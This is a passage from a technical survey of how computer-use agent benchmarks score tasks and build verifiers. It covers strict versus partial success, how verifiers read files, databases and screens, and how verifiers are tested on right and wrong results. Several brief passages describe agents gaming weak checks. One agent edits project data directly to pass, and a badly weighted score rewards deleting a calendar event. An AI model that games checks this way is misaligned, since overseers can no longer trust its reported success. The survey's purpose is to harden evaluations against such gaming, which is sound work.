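| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, on the offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | Google, on the offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
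| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |

The best strict result has risen from 20.6% to 32.0% since June, or roughly doubled if Anthropic's modified version of the test counts. The rows are not fully comparable because the companies used different releases, graders and subsets of the tasks. Simular and Snorkel AI also helped to create the benchmark. Still, every system for which Steel lists both figures left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

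### Which figure a report gives

These announcements usually lead with the partial score, which readers can easily mistake for the share of tasks completed. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) called Sai's 73% a success rate and concluded that the agent could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human intervention. Sai's strict success rate was 28.25%, so a person would have had to finish, correct or redo nearly three quarters of the tasks.

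Terms vary between organisations. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page calls strict success "binary completion", and Epoch AI calls it "binary accuracy". In OmniStepBench, however, "accuracy" is the average of task scores that can include partial credit. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% as a score, and Steel identifies it as a partial score.

The same ambiguity affects the original OSWorld. Yuan and colleagues describe its scoring as pass or fail, but some of its tasks return fractions. This is why, in *Work2Skill*, GPT-5.5's mean score on OSWorld-Verified is 3.5 percentage points higher than the share of tasks it fully completed. Mistaking the mean score for a success rate causes a small error there, but on MyPCBench it would raise the reported success rate from 23% to 75%.

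### When the two measures rank agents differently

In the June results for OSWorld 2.0, when both models could send several actions at once, GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7, 49.5% against 48.9%. By strict success, which requires every detail of a task to be right, Claude led 18.2% to 13.0%, a difference of about six tasks. GPT-5.5 had the higher partial score because it earned more credit on tasks it didn't finish.

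Three of the newer systems rank in the order Sai, Claude Opus 5 (in Snorkel AI's run) and Muse Spark 1.3 by partial score, but in the reverse order by strict success. Neither order is reliable, because Sai and Muse Spark are only about four tasks apart on strict success and the runs took place under different conditions.

Using more computation can also raise an agent's partial score without raising its strict success rate. Steel lists two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differ in how long the model reasoned before acting. With maximum instead of medium reasoning, the partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, while strict success fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. The extra reasoning apparently helped the model get further on many tasks it didn't finish, without helping it finish more of them.

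Even when the model is the same, the agent software with the higher full-pass rate can have the lower mean score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official results of WeaveBench, a benchmark of 114 long tasks that mix screen and command-line work. With the agent software OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the tasks in full and had a mean score of 0.482. With Hermes Agent, it passed 28.1% but had a higher mean score, 0.516.

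Ma and colleagues also tested their own software, which keeps a list of a task's requirements. One copy of the model assigns a piece of work, a second carries it out, and a third inspects the files and applications but cannot change them. The software marks a requirement as complete only when the inspection supports it. With Qwen 3.7-Plus as the model, the software raised the share of WeaveBench tasks passed in full from 51.8% to 80.7% and the mean score from 0.702 to 0.835.

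Strict success rose by more than twice as many points as the mean score. We would expect this if the inspections mainly caught the last few errors in nearly finished work. If only one of a task's ten conditions is false, correcting it raises the task's partial score by 0.1 and its strict success from 0 to 1.

### The case for partial credit

Yuan and colleagues adopted partial scores because a pass-or-fail verdict gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and to one that omits a final check. Separate checkpoints can also help a developer see what went wrong. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to enter approved purchases in a workbook while a manager changes the rules by chat message. Two agents failed this task in ways that need different fixes. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row, while Claude Opus 4.7 left that row intact but missed an approval that arrived late.

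Final-state checkpoints can't show when an error occurred or detect progress that leaves no trace in the final state. Some researchers therefore score subgoals reached during the run. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, many of which depend on earlier ones. Language models, guided by more than 67,000 human annotations, judge whether the agent fulfilled each subgoal. The results can distinguish an agent that mistypes from one that clicks in the wrong place. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld.

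Subgoals can branch. For the supplier errand, a test author could draw them as a graph with arrows from each subgoal to those that depend on it. Finding Thursday's call would come before moving it, while correcting the spreadsheet would be on a separate branch. The partial score would be the share of subgoals reached. As with the milestones in AndroidLens, this score can include credit for results that the agent later destroys, unless the verifier checks them again at the end. It can also penalise an agent for taking a valid route that the test author didn't foresee.

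Partial scores are also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour in the attempts that scored best. If the model has a 5% chance of completing a task, eight independent attempts will all fail about 66% of the time. Strict scoring then gives every attempt a zero, which leaves no basis for preferring one to another. Partial scores may still differ, so the model can learn from the attempt that came closest.

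### Credit for work a user cannot use

In OSWorld 2.0, an agent that filed an expense claim scored 0.76. It submitted the form with errors in the location for the daily allowance and without some of the required images. For the user, this may be worse than an unsubmitted draft, because the faulty claim has already gone to an approver. A partial score doesn't measure how much work remains for the user, who first has to find what is wrong or missing.

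Badly chosen conditions can even reward harm. In the supplier errand, an agent that does nothing scores 0.2 with equal weights, because the fifth postcondition, that nothing else has changed, is true from the start. An agent that deletes Thursday's call and then stops scores 0.4, even though the call is no longer on the calendar at all. Training a model on this score would favor deleting the call over leaving it alone.

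The author of the test can prevent this by multiplying conditions that are useful only together and averaging the resulting groups. With the errand's five postconditions numbered as before, one such score is:

*c₅* × (*c₁c₂* + *c₃* + *c₄*) / 3

An agent that does nothing now scores 0, and so does one that only deletes the call. An agent that moves the call correctly scores one third, and one that does everything except the email scores two thirds. An agent that makes an unrequested change scores 0, however much of the task it completes.

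## How a verifier reads the state of applications

To test a postcondition, a verifier needs the relevant data from the application. In the supplier errand, the event is in a calendar database, the date is in a spreadsheet file and the message is in a mail folder. A screenshot of the agent's last screen would show at most two of these, so the verifier has to read each from where the application stores it. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions for OSWorld's 369 tasks. They spent about two hours on average developing and examining the check for each task.

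### One check in OSWorld, from set-up to score

One OSWorld task involves a browser and a spreadsheet. The user has a workbook with links to several professors' homepages and asks the agent to fill in their email addresses. The test has five steps:

1. The test software starts a virtual machine and restores it from a snapshot, which is a stored copy of a computer's complete state. It then launches Chrome, downloads the workbook to the desktop and opens it in LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program.
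2. The agent works until it declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches its step limit.
3. The software does some post-processing. It brings the workbook's window to the front, waits half a second, presses Ctrl+S to save and waits another half second.
4. A function called a getter copies the workbook out of the virtual machine. Another getter downloads a reference workbook that already contains the correct addresses.
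5. A metric function called compare_table compares the data in the first sheet of each workbook and returns a score.

The verdict depends only on that sheet, so an agent that found the addresses through a search engine would pass without opening any of the links.

For 30 of the 369 tasks, the verifier reads no application state because the request is impossible. One of these asks the agent to convert a PNG image to SVG with the image editor GIMP. The agent scores 1 by declaring the task infeasible.

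Some tasks need several metrics. The OSWorld guide to task files explains that an author can join them with "and", so that all must pass, or with "or", so that one is enough. In one task, the user asks for a PDF of a document under the same file name but doesn't specify a folder. Four getters look for the file on the desktop, in Documents, in Downloads and in the home folder. The function compare_pdfs compares each result with a reference PDF, and the agent passes if any of them matches. The supplier errand would need "and", with separate getters for the calendar, the workbook and the sent mail.

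An author can also put several conditions inside one metric. Another task requires three pivot tables, which summarise data by category, under a formatted heading. The metric compare_table applies two rules to the same workbook. One compares the pivot tables with those in a reference file, and the other checks the heading's text, fill colour, font colour and bold type.

### What each channel shows

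**Saved files** are the main source of information for checking office work. OSWorld's functions open a workbook, document or presentation with standard programming libraries and read its text, cell values and formatting. If a library doesn't support a property, the functions read it from the XML inside the file. This gives exact values, including those on sheets or pages that are off screen. But the file doesn't include the agent's unsaved changes, and its contents alone don't show how they got there.

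**Application databases** hold records such as calendar events, messages and transactions. A verifier can query all of them, whereas the screen may show only one week or one folder. Developers design these databases for their own program, which can make them hard for a verifier to read. Some information may be encrypted. For example, OSWorld's verifier uses a separate decryption tool to read account details in the mail program Thunderbird. Other values, such as dates or sums of money, need conversion because the application stores them in its own format.

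**Browser debugging ports** let an outside program inspect a running browser. OSWorld launches Chrome with such a port open and connects to it through Playwright, a library for controlling browsers. The verifier can then read which tabs are open and what the pages contain. This shows the browser's state, which may differ from what the website's server recorded. For example, a page can display a completed order form that the server never received.

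**Programming interfaces** provide data from other running applications. *OpenComputer* uses UNO, the interface of the LibreOffice office suite, to access the open document, including unsaved edits. This works only while LibreOffice is running. Xie and colleagues use a similar interface to query the media player VLC. For the code editor VS Code, they wrote an extension that they call when they need information for a check.

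Some results exist only on the screen. If the user asks for a draft email to send personally, there may be no finished record to query. OSWorld's verifier then reads the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's buttons and text that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. The tree covers only what the interface exposes, and Xie and colleagues warn that developers don't always label elements clearly.

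**Server records** can confirm that something arrived outside the agent's computer. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to upload images from documents in an email to Google Drive, using numbers as file names. A getter queries Google Drive for 1.png, 2.png and 3.png in the folder "figures", and a metric compares them with three reference images. Such checks depend on an account and a network that the testers don't fully control. OSWorld's eight Google Drive tasks can fail during set-up when the computer's internet address changes, so Xie and colleagues allow testers to leave them out and report results on the remaining 361 tasks.

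**Self-hosted websites** avoid this dependence because the testers run both the pages and the databases behind them. WebArena's copies of common websites work this way. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web, uses 18 custom-built applications in 180 tasks. On Linux, for example, the verifier reads the cart's contents, the order total and the delivery address from the shopping application's local service.

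These applications also log events such as submitted orders and transfers. A verifier can use the log to find duplicates, like the bank transfer that the agent submitted twice in one OS-Omni run. The disadvantage of these applications is that the agent never uses the real service, whose layout, security checks and delays may be harder to handle.

### Reading a phone

On phones, verifiers do much of this through the Android debug bridge (ADB), a tool that lets a computer control an Android phone or emulator. It can copy files, query databases and read system settings. In AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues read state through the same mechanisms that the apps use to store their data. If the task is to send a text message, the function message_exists checks the phone's message database for the right number and text. If the task is to make a drawing, file_exists checks for the file in the Pictures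 folder.

One task asks for a timer that is set but not running. Its check, timer_displays, reads the elements on the screen when it runs, so an agent that set the timer correctly and then returned to the home screen could fail.

AndroidWorld builds on AndroidEnv, which required researchers to modify an app's source code so that it logged the events needed for scoring. AndroidWorld leaves the apps unchanged, so its checks also work on apps whose source code is unavailable, and authors can reuse a check across apps. The checks take details such as names and dates as inputs, so a single check can handle the random values in each version of a task.

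Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and can keep their data on the phone. This choice makes the state easy to reset and read, but it excludes many common services that store records on a company's servers. Even local data can be hard to reach, because Android normally prevents one app from reading another's private files. Shen and colleagues check an expense tracker called Oinkoin by using administrator access on the emulator to copy the app's database.

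### On the screen, saved or synchronised

When an agent changes a value, the new value may at first exist only in the open application. It reaches a file or database when the agent or the application saves it, and it reaches another device or a server only after synchronisation. The verdict can therefore depend on where and when the verifier reads the value.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,910 short tasks with individual web controls, such as date pickers and filterable tables. It counts only the committed state, meaning the state after the control has accepted the change. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter Invoices to late payments in euros and click that table's "Apply" button. The verifier checks that both filters are correct, that the agent applied them, and that the other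 two tables are still unfiltered. An agent that selects the right filters but never clicks "Apply" fails.

When a control takes effect immediately, Guan and colleagues accept its live state, so a change can count as "committed" without being saved to disk. A code check inside the page reads the control directly, and a success banner appears once the state is correct. The banner also ends the run, so the agent gets credit for reaching the right state even if it doesn't recognise that it has finished.

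OpenComputer's final save and OSWorld's Ctrl+S in the professors' workbook are more lenient, because they let an agent get credit for an edit it never saved. That is reasonable if the researchers want to know whether an agent can edit a spreadsheet. But it overstates what the user would have received, since a colleague who opened the file from the shared folder would still find the old version.

A forced save can also count against an agent. If the agent saves a correct workbook and then accidentally types into a cell, the test software will save that edit too. The method doesn't suit every kind of unfinished work. If the test software pressed "Send" on a draft in the supplier errand, it would be doing part of the agent's task.

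Some applications need a different kind of post-processing. In an OSWorld task where the agent must change the number of undo steps in GIMP, the test software closes the program with Ctrl+Q before the getter reads the settings file. Closing GIMP lets it save any setting that is still only in memory.

OS-Omni mostly checks stored results, and Shen and colleagues list failures to save or commit a change among the four most common groups of errors. But their Windows scripts force a save when necessary. They don't describe this step for the equivalent macOS checks, so the same unsaved edit might pass on Windows and fail on macOS.

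Even after the agent has saved its work, the verifier can miss changes if it reads the state too early or copies only some of the files. SQLite, a database format that many applications use, may write recent changes to a separate log before adding them to the main file. A verifier that copies only the main file can miss an event the agent has just created, so some OS-Omni checks also copy the accompanying files. For web applications that keep their data in Chrome's local storage, the test software first makes the browser write that data to disk. Other checks read the state repeatedly until it stops changing.

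A verifier that waits before reading the state gives the agent credit for work that the application completes on its own. This is usually fair, because the user would get the same result a few seconds later. But the wait needs a limit, since a message that normally leaves the outbox in three seconds may never leave if it is still there after a minute.

### When a reading fails

A verifier can fail to read an application's state even when the agent completed the task. If the agent quits Chrome and restarts it from the desktop, the new browser may not have the debugging port open, in which case the getter cannot connect. OSWorld's post-processing can reopen certain applications before the getters run, but the task writer has to anticipate the problem.

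Software updates can cause another kind of failure by renaming a database column or moving a setting to another file. If the verifier's query then stops with an error, the testers will probably notice. A query that still runs but returns nothing is more dangerous. In the supplier errand, an empty list of events makes the first postcondition false, because it requires a call on Monday, but makes the second true, because it requires that there be no call on Thursday. A verifier can guard against this by also looking for an unrelated event that the set-up placed in the calendar.

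Benchmarks reduce the risk by fixing software versions. AndroidWorld uses Android 13 and a fixed version of each open-source app, and OSWorld's checks were written for particular versions of LibreOffice and Thunderbird. Testers can't fix the version of a live website. One OSWorld task opens a baby-name site, and the user asks which names are similar to "Carl". The getter reads the address of the active tab, and the metric compares it with a stored address that ends in "carl-853". If the site renumbered its pages, every agent that opened the right page would fail. The check also doesn't include the agent's answer, so an agent can pass by opening the page without answering the question.

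Xie and colleagues fetch some reference values at checking time, such as a paper's citation count, because a stored value would soon be wrong. In one task, the user asks the agent to save a blog post as a PDF on the desktop under the default file name. A getter produces a second PDF from the live page, and compare_pdfs compares the two. If the blog's author has corrected a paragraph since the test was written, both PDFs will contain the correction.

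Some problems remain even with a fresh reference. The getter looks for the agent's PDF at a fixed path that includes the post's title. If the blogger changed the title, Chrome would suggest a different file name, and the getter would look for a file that doesn't exist. And if a paper gains a citation between the agent's visit and the check, the fresh reference no longer matches an answer that was correct when the agent gave it.

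OSWorld's task files include a field for how likely the environment is to change, which can be low, medium or high. The blog task is marked "medium" and the baby-name task "low", although the baby-name task depends on a commercial website. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a version of the benchmark that fixes tasks users had reported as faulty.

### Undetermined and error

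Under the scoring rule that Xie and colleagues published, every run that earns no credit scores 0. A 0 should mean that the agent didn't complete the task, but a lost connection between the verifier and the browser can produce the same score as an agent that did nothing.

OS-Omni's evaluators, published in November 2026, return "pass", "fail", "undetermined" or "error", with a message and diagnostic data. Most fetch the evidence, convert it into structured records, and test the task's conditions on those records. "Fail" is appropriate when the records contradict a condition, for example because the cart holds two packets of coffee instead of one. If the evaluator crashes before it can compare anything, the result is "error", and the testers need to repair the test or repeat the run. "Undetermined" is for evidence that is readable but doesn't show whether the conditions are met.

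Shen and colleagues send a case to human reviewers when fixed rules can't cover every acceptable outcome. The reviewers inspect the instruction, screenshots, actions and final files. If they override the automatic result, they record which final state they accepted and why the check was insufficient. They may not use this procedure to pass a run in which the agent simply failed the task.

Separating these verdicts can change an agent's score. GPT-6 Astra completed 201 of OS-Omni's 300 tasks, or 67.0%. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of its 99 failures were caused by faults in the test. Excluding them would raise its success rate to 201 out of 285, or 70.5%. Shen and colleagues' rules therefore call for reporting the share of invalid runs alongside the success rate, so that readers can see how many runs the testers excluded.

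When a verifier can't read an application's state, the agent may have caused the error by filling the disk, damaging a database or shutting down a service the verifier needs. Excluding that run would hide a serious failure, so testers need to examine errors before attributing them to the test.

### Reading the supplier errand

The following pseudocode collects the data for the supplier errand. It does not yet decide whether any postcondition holds.

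```
function read_state(machine):
    wait until calendar and mail data stop changing,
        for at most 10 seconds
    try:
        db = copy calendar database and its log
        events = title, date and start time of every event in db
        convert event times to the user's time zone

        if the project spreadsheet exists:
            book = open a copy of the saved file
            call_date = date in the cell for the supplier call
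        else:
            call_date = MISSING

        sent = recipients and text of every message in Sent
        other = all other files and records the test tracks
    if anything above cannot be read:
        return ERROR
    return events, call_date, sent, other
```

The verifier uses the list *events* to check the first two postconditions, *call_date* for the third, *sent* for the fourth and *other* for most of the fifth. For the fifth, it also needs the rest of the calendar, spreadsheet and mail, and a copy of the starting state for comparison.

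If the spreadsheet is missing, the third postcondition is false and the agent fails. If the spreadsheet exists but won't open, the code returns an error instead of a failure, because either the agent or the test software may have damaged it. The code never forces a save, so Monday's date counts only if it has been saved to the file. It also doesn't search the outbox, so a message still there after ten seconds doesn't count as sent.

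## Turning a request into conditions and testing the verifier

A verifier checks the calendar, the spreadsheet and the sent mail against conditions that the test's author wrote before any agent attempted the task, usually with one good result in mind. Agents then produce results the author didn't foresee, some of them correct. The conditions must accept every correct result and reject near misses, such as a call entered on the wrong Monday.

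### Accepting any of several states

The simplest verifier compares the final state with one stored reference state. This works when the request settles every detail, but many requests leave some open. In one *EgoUseBench* task, a user wearing smart glasses asks an agent to order the tortillas they are using and then a spread. More than one product or package size may be right. The benchmark therefore stores a set of acceptable states for each task and tests the final state against all of them:

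Success(*x*) = 1 if N(*x*) = N(*g*) for at least one *g* in G, and 0 otherwise.

Here *x* is the final state of the website and G is the set of acceptable states. N is a normalisation function that reduces a state to the details that matter, which in this benchmark are the selected items, their quantities and any required fields.

Suppose the user wants 20 tortillas and one jar of spread. If the author has registered two packs of ten as equivalent to one pack of twenty, N turns a cart with the jar and either option into "20 tortillas, 1 jar". N also ignores the order in which the cart displays the items. If a second brand is acceptable, the author adds another state to G. A cart with the right items plus a bag of crisps fails because the formula requires equality.

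Conversions like this need limits. EgoUseBench adds up equivalent packages when the user asks for a total quantity, but applies a minimum capacity to each container separately. Two half-litre bottles satisfy a request for a litre of juice, but not a request for a bottle that can hold a litre.

The set G can also change during a run, because EgoUseBench's users sometimes revise their requests. A cart that was correct at step 3 may be wrong at step 5 even if its contents haven't changed. The verifier uses the final set, so an agent that bought the wrong item early can still pass by replacing it.

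The formula is reliable only if G is correct, and a task author can easily overlook an acceptable product among thousands. EgoUseBench's websites are frozen copies with fixed catalogues, including 11,660 products, which makes a systematic search possible. A separate coding agent solves each task before it sees the proposed answers, then checks whether they are complete. Two people also reviewed 40 tasks. Each accepted 38, and both accepted 36. Of the other four, one reviewer marked one as a problem, and the remaining three were each marked "uncertain" by one reviewer. This suggests that most of the answer sets are sound, but with a sample of only 40, the true share of tasks that both reviewers would accept could plausibly be from about 77% to 96%.

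### Formats and tolerances

In the supplier errand, much of the normalisation concerns dates. Suppose the test's clock is set to Wednesday 7 October 2026, so "Monday" means 12 October. A spreadsheet can display that date as "12/10/2026", "10/12/2026" or "12 Oct", depending on its settings. A verifier that compares text would reject two of these. Excel normally stores all three as the same number, 46307, so a verifier that reads the stored value would accept them all.

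An alternative is to list the acceptable forms of each answer. For *WorkArena*, a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose ten other ways of writing each answer to a question about the company's knowledge base, and inspected the results. If the expected answer is "8.5/10", the verifier also accepts "85%" and "8.5 out of 10". A list is easy to inspect, but it can miss correct answers written in other forms.

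Normalisation can also remove details that the task requires. The verifier accepts every state that N reduces to an acceptable one, so it cannot test anything N discards. If N removed the quantities from a shopping cart, the verifier would accept five jars when the task required one. If N removed the time zone from the supplier call, the verifier would accept 10:00 in London when the task required 10:00 in New York.

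A verifier usually needs a tolerance for measured or calculated numbers. It accepts a value *v* if |*v* − *r*| ≤ *ε*, where *r* is the reference value and *ε* is the tolerance. The tolerance should be larger than any harmless variation, such as rounding, and smaller than the smallest mistake that matters. In one *OpenComputer* task, the agent must calculate commissions of 10% on monthly sales above 20,000, 8% on sales of at least 10,000 and 5% on the rest. A tolerance of one cent is safe here because rounding changes a commission by less than a cent, while the wrong rate changes it by hundreds when monthly sales exceed 10,000.

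Even with a tight tolerance, a check can't catch an error that doesn't change any result in the workbook. An agent might apply the 10% commission rate to sales of 20,000 or more, instead of only to sales above 20,000. This changes the result only for a sale of exactly 20,000, so the task author has to include such a sale in the workbook and check its commission.

In the same task, the user asks for a nested IF formula, so the verifier is right to check that the cell contains an IF formula as well as the correct rate. If the user had asked only to calculate the commissions, this check would wrongly reject an agent that used a lookup table. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, a system in which language models write verifiers, instruct the models to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct results from wrong ones. The models seem to need this rule, because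 without the system's guidance their verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

### Requests that cannot be met

If a request is impossible, G is empty, so the formula gives every agent a 0. The author then has to define success differently, normally as reporting that the task cannot be done, as in OSWorld's infeasible tasks and some of DevicesWorld's.

Suppose the supplier's address appears nowhere in the test environment. The agent can still move the call and correct the spreadsheet, but it cannot send the email. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it should do the first two parts or change nothing until the user supplies the address, so the task's author should either settle this in the instruction or accept both. Either way, the verifier should inspect the applications, because a verifier that checks only whether the agent reported the task as impossible would also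 pass an agent that deleted the calendar before reporting this.

Some tasks leave out something the agent needs but provide it on request. In an *OSWorld 2.0* task about a visa document, the programme costs $18,000 but the financial certificate on file shows only $12,000. The agent is supposed to notice the shortfall and ask a simulated user for a new certificate. The simulated user knows only what was configured for the test, so the correct result stays fixed even though the agent cannot reach it alone.

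### Keeping the task and the verifier aligned

An impossible task should be impossible on purpose. Li and colleagues set out requirements for DevicesWorld that prevent accidental impossibility and other mismatches between a task and its verifier:

- The agent can find or work out every fact the verifier checks from the instruction or from the environment.
- The software supports every operation the task needs.
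- The set-up does not already satisfy the goal.
- The verifier enforces no requirement that is absent from both the instruction and the environment.

In the supplier errand, the first rule means the set-up must store the supplier's address where the agent can look it up. The third rule applies to the set of postconditions as a whole, because the fifth postcondition is always true at the start. But if the spreadsheet mistakenly started with Monday's date in it, an agent could skip that part of the errand and still pass.

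The fourth rule forbids the verifier from requiring a particular subject line, since the user never asked for one. Whether it can require the call to stay the same length is less clear. The user didn't mention length, but a half-hour call normally stays half an hour long when it is moved. The verifier's author can reasonably require this, because the original length is in the calendar and the fifth postcondition protects it. Company policies can also add requirements that the user didn't state. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, only the policy says that an agent must confirm a refund with the customer beforehand. Such a requirement is fair if the agent can read the policy.

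He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWeave*, try to prevent mismatches between the instruction and the completion check by writing the task as a program first. The program might find a meeting in one phone app, read its time and create a note with that time in another. Running it directly on the apps' code shows that the task is feasible and records the correct values. A language model then writes the instruction from the program, and the completion check reuses the program's recorded answers and its tests of each change. Because both use the same names and dates, the instruction cannot ask for Tuesday while the check expects Wednesday. For intermediate values, such as the meeting's time, the instruction gives only the source, so the agent has to look them up.

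This method produced 2,198 tasks, but it requires a simulator whose code the researchers control. The language model could still describe the program badly, and a mistake in the program would appear in both the instruction and the check.

### Four results of the supplier errand

An author who follows these rules can still write a careless condition. The table shows two valid results that such a condition would reject and two wrong results it would accept.

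| Result | Careless condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes Thursday's event and creates an identical one on Monday 12 October at 10:00 | The event with the original internal ID starts on Monday at 10:00 | Rejects a valid result |
| The email gives the new time as "10 am on 12 October" | The email contains "Monday" and "10:00" | Rejects a valid result |
| The call is on Monday 19 October at 10:00 | There is a supplier call on a Monday at 10:00 | Accepts a wrong result |
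| The email reads "Monday at 10:00 is no good, so let's stay with Thursday" | The email contains "Monday" and "10:00" | Accepts a wrong result |

The calendar conditions are easy to fix. The verifier should look for a supplier call by its title and full date, whatever its internal ID. If the original event had notes or a video link, the new one must have them too, which the verifier can check by comparing it with the starting state.

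The email is harder to check because a single condition is both too strict and too loose. Converting "10 am on 12 October" to a standard date and time makes the condition less strict, but the misleading email still passes because it also contains the right date and time. In OSWorld 2.0, Yuan and colleagues handle such cases with a flexible program or a model judge with a narrow checklist if the valid results fall within known bounds. Otherwise they tighten the instruction or remove the task. Here the task's author could ask the agent to send a calendar invitation, which stores the time in a separate field.

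### Testing with right and wrong results

A verifier is a program, so its author can test it on final states whose correct verdict is known. The first should be a state in which the task was completed correctly. Each WorkArena task has four functions, which set up the task, check the result, clean up, and optionally complete the task automatically. The last function, *cheat*, follows a human-written script that clicks and types in the browser. The script for registering a piece of hardware takes about 47 actions.

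Drouin and colleagues use the scripts to confirm that each task is feasible and to provide correct examples for agents to learn from. The scripts also help with maintenance, because if one stops working after a ServiceNow update, its task may need repair.

A script like this would probably have exposed the OSWorld task that, according to Qian, nobody can complete on the released virtual machine. But it follows only one route to one result, so it would probably miss the more common fault in Qian's audit. OSWorld's checks had rejected valid alternative solutions in 14.0% of the failures examined.

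The next test is an idle run, in which the agent does nothing and should fail. Veritas sends a new verifier back to the model for one rewrite if it accepts the task's starting state. This catches set-ups that already satisfy the goal and conditions that only require something to be absent.

An idle run is easy to reject, so authors also need to test the verifier on wrong results that are nearly right. EgoUseBench starts from an accepted state and removes a required item, adds an unrelated one, changes a quantity or keeps an outdated choice. The verifier must reject each altered state unless it matches another acceptable one. Zhang and colleagues cut a reference solution short or corrupt one of its output files. They also require that deleting any check from the verifier changes the verdict on at least one test state. If no verdict changes, the test states never exercised that check.

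For the supplier errand, this requires at least five wrong states, each violating one postcondition and satisfying the other four. One of them has the call on both days. If a programmer accidentally deleted the second postcondition, that no call remains on Thursday, the verifier would accept this state and the test would reveal the mistake. A state with no call at all would not reveal it, because that state would still fail the first postcondition.

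Authors can still overlook near misses. One OpenComputer task asks for staccato marks on all four cello notes in the fourth measure of a score "and nowhere else". One check requires staccato marks in the fourth measure, and another requires exactly four in the whole score. A score with all four marks on the violin part would satisfy both. The published list gives only representative checks, so the complete verifier may catch this error, but an author would have to think of the error to test for it.

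The starting data should vary too. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write verifiers for tasks in copies of business web services such as Slack and Box, then changed the starting data but not the instruction. In one task, the agent has to assign an item called Plot B3 to somebody and preserve its status. The status was "Active" when a model wrote the verifier, and one version of the verifier hard-coded that word. When the status started as "Dormant", this version rejected a correct result and accepted a wrong change to "Active". Another version compared the status before and after the run, and it judged every test state correctly.

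Of the 172 programs that judged every test state correctly with the original data, 163 still did so with the new data. The other nine, about one in twenty, had a fault that tests on the original data had not revealed. Ning and colleagues found some more faults with a stricter test, in which they replayed a result that had been correct before the change. Such tests are especially important for benchmarks that fill their tasks with random names and dates, as AndroidWorld does.

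Repeated runs can also expose faults. Zhang and colleagues require three runs of a verifier to agree. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) describes a validation agent that builds each task's environment twice and compares the files, calendars, notes and email. If the copies differ, two agents could face different tasks under the same name. The validation agent also checks whether the scoring is objective, then combines its findings into a score out of 100. Tasks that score above 80 enter the benchmark, so a task with a fault in a lightly weighted area could still be admitted.

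### Trying the task with people and agents

All these tests depend on somebody imagining the right and wrong results. Expert review helps but does not find everything. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming repairs, and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Researchers kept 500 of the better tasks, but a year later 26 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

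Reviewers find more flaws in a verifier if they try to make it misjudge a result. For *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a benchmark of general-purpose agents, four reviewers wrote alternative legitimate solutions to see whether the scoring was too strict. They also looked for shortcuts that would pass without completing the task.

Yuan and colleagues use three stages of quality assurance for OSWorld 2.0, whose long workflows leave more room for mistakes:

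1. A coding agent writes unit tests, which are small programs that run the scoring rules on the expected solutions.
2. Two people independently complete the task from beginning to end. They check that the environment contains what they need, that the rules capture the intended result, and that the checkpoints cover the main work with sensible weights.
3. Several leading agents attempt the task. Their runs can show solutions that the author didn't anticipate and gaps in the scoring.

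If any stage reveals a disagreement, the team revises the task or its scoring. It removes tasks that remain ambiguous or infeasible.

Throughout this process, the team looks for two faults. The first is giving credit for work that doesn't satisfy the request. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the verifier checks only the places along the way, a driving route through the same places would pass. Adding a condition that the route be for walking would fix this, but a walking route with a detour could still pass unless the verifier also checked the distance. The second fault is taking points off a correct solution, perhaps because of a harmless difference in formatting.

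The stages complement one another because people and agents make different attempts. A person who has understood the request has little reason to choose a driving route, but an agent may choose one by mistake or because it has found a way to edit the project's data directly. Agents are less useful for testing whether the verifier accepts finished work, because even the best agent in the original experiments left most of the tasks unfinished. For those tasks, the evidence that a correct result passes has to come from the unit tests and the two people.

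The team validates its model judges in a similar way. It tests each judge's prompt on correct states and similar-looking incorrect ones, and uses the prompt only if the verdicts are consistently accurate. On states from 20 tasks, four models agreed with human annotators on 93.0% to 98.5% of the checkpoints.

Some faults appear only after publication. When Yuan and colleagues correct one, they issue a new numbered release and leave the old one unchanged, because scores under the old and new conditions aren't comparable.

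### Building and repairing verifiers automatically

OpenComputer, published in May 2026, automates most of the work of writing and testing conditions for 33 desktop applications. A coding agent writes one verifier module for each application. The agent first lists what can be inspected, such as a document's contents, the preferences or the browsing history, and chooses a way to read each. The finished modules have an average of 17.7 commands each, which return data or test a condition. Each task combines several of these commands, so the task's author doesn't have to write new code each time.

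The coding agent also writes a test plan for the module, with cases that should pass and cases that should fail. The plan covers common problems such as a missing file or an application that isn't running. The coding agent runs these tests on the real application and repairs the module until they pass.

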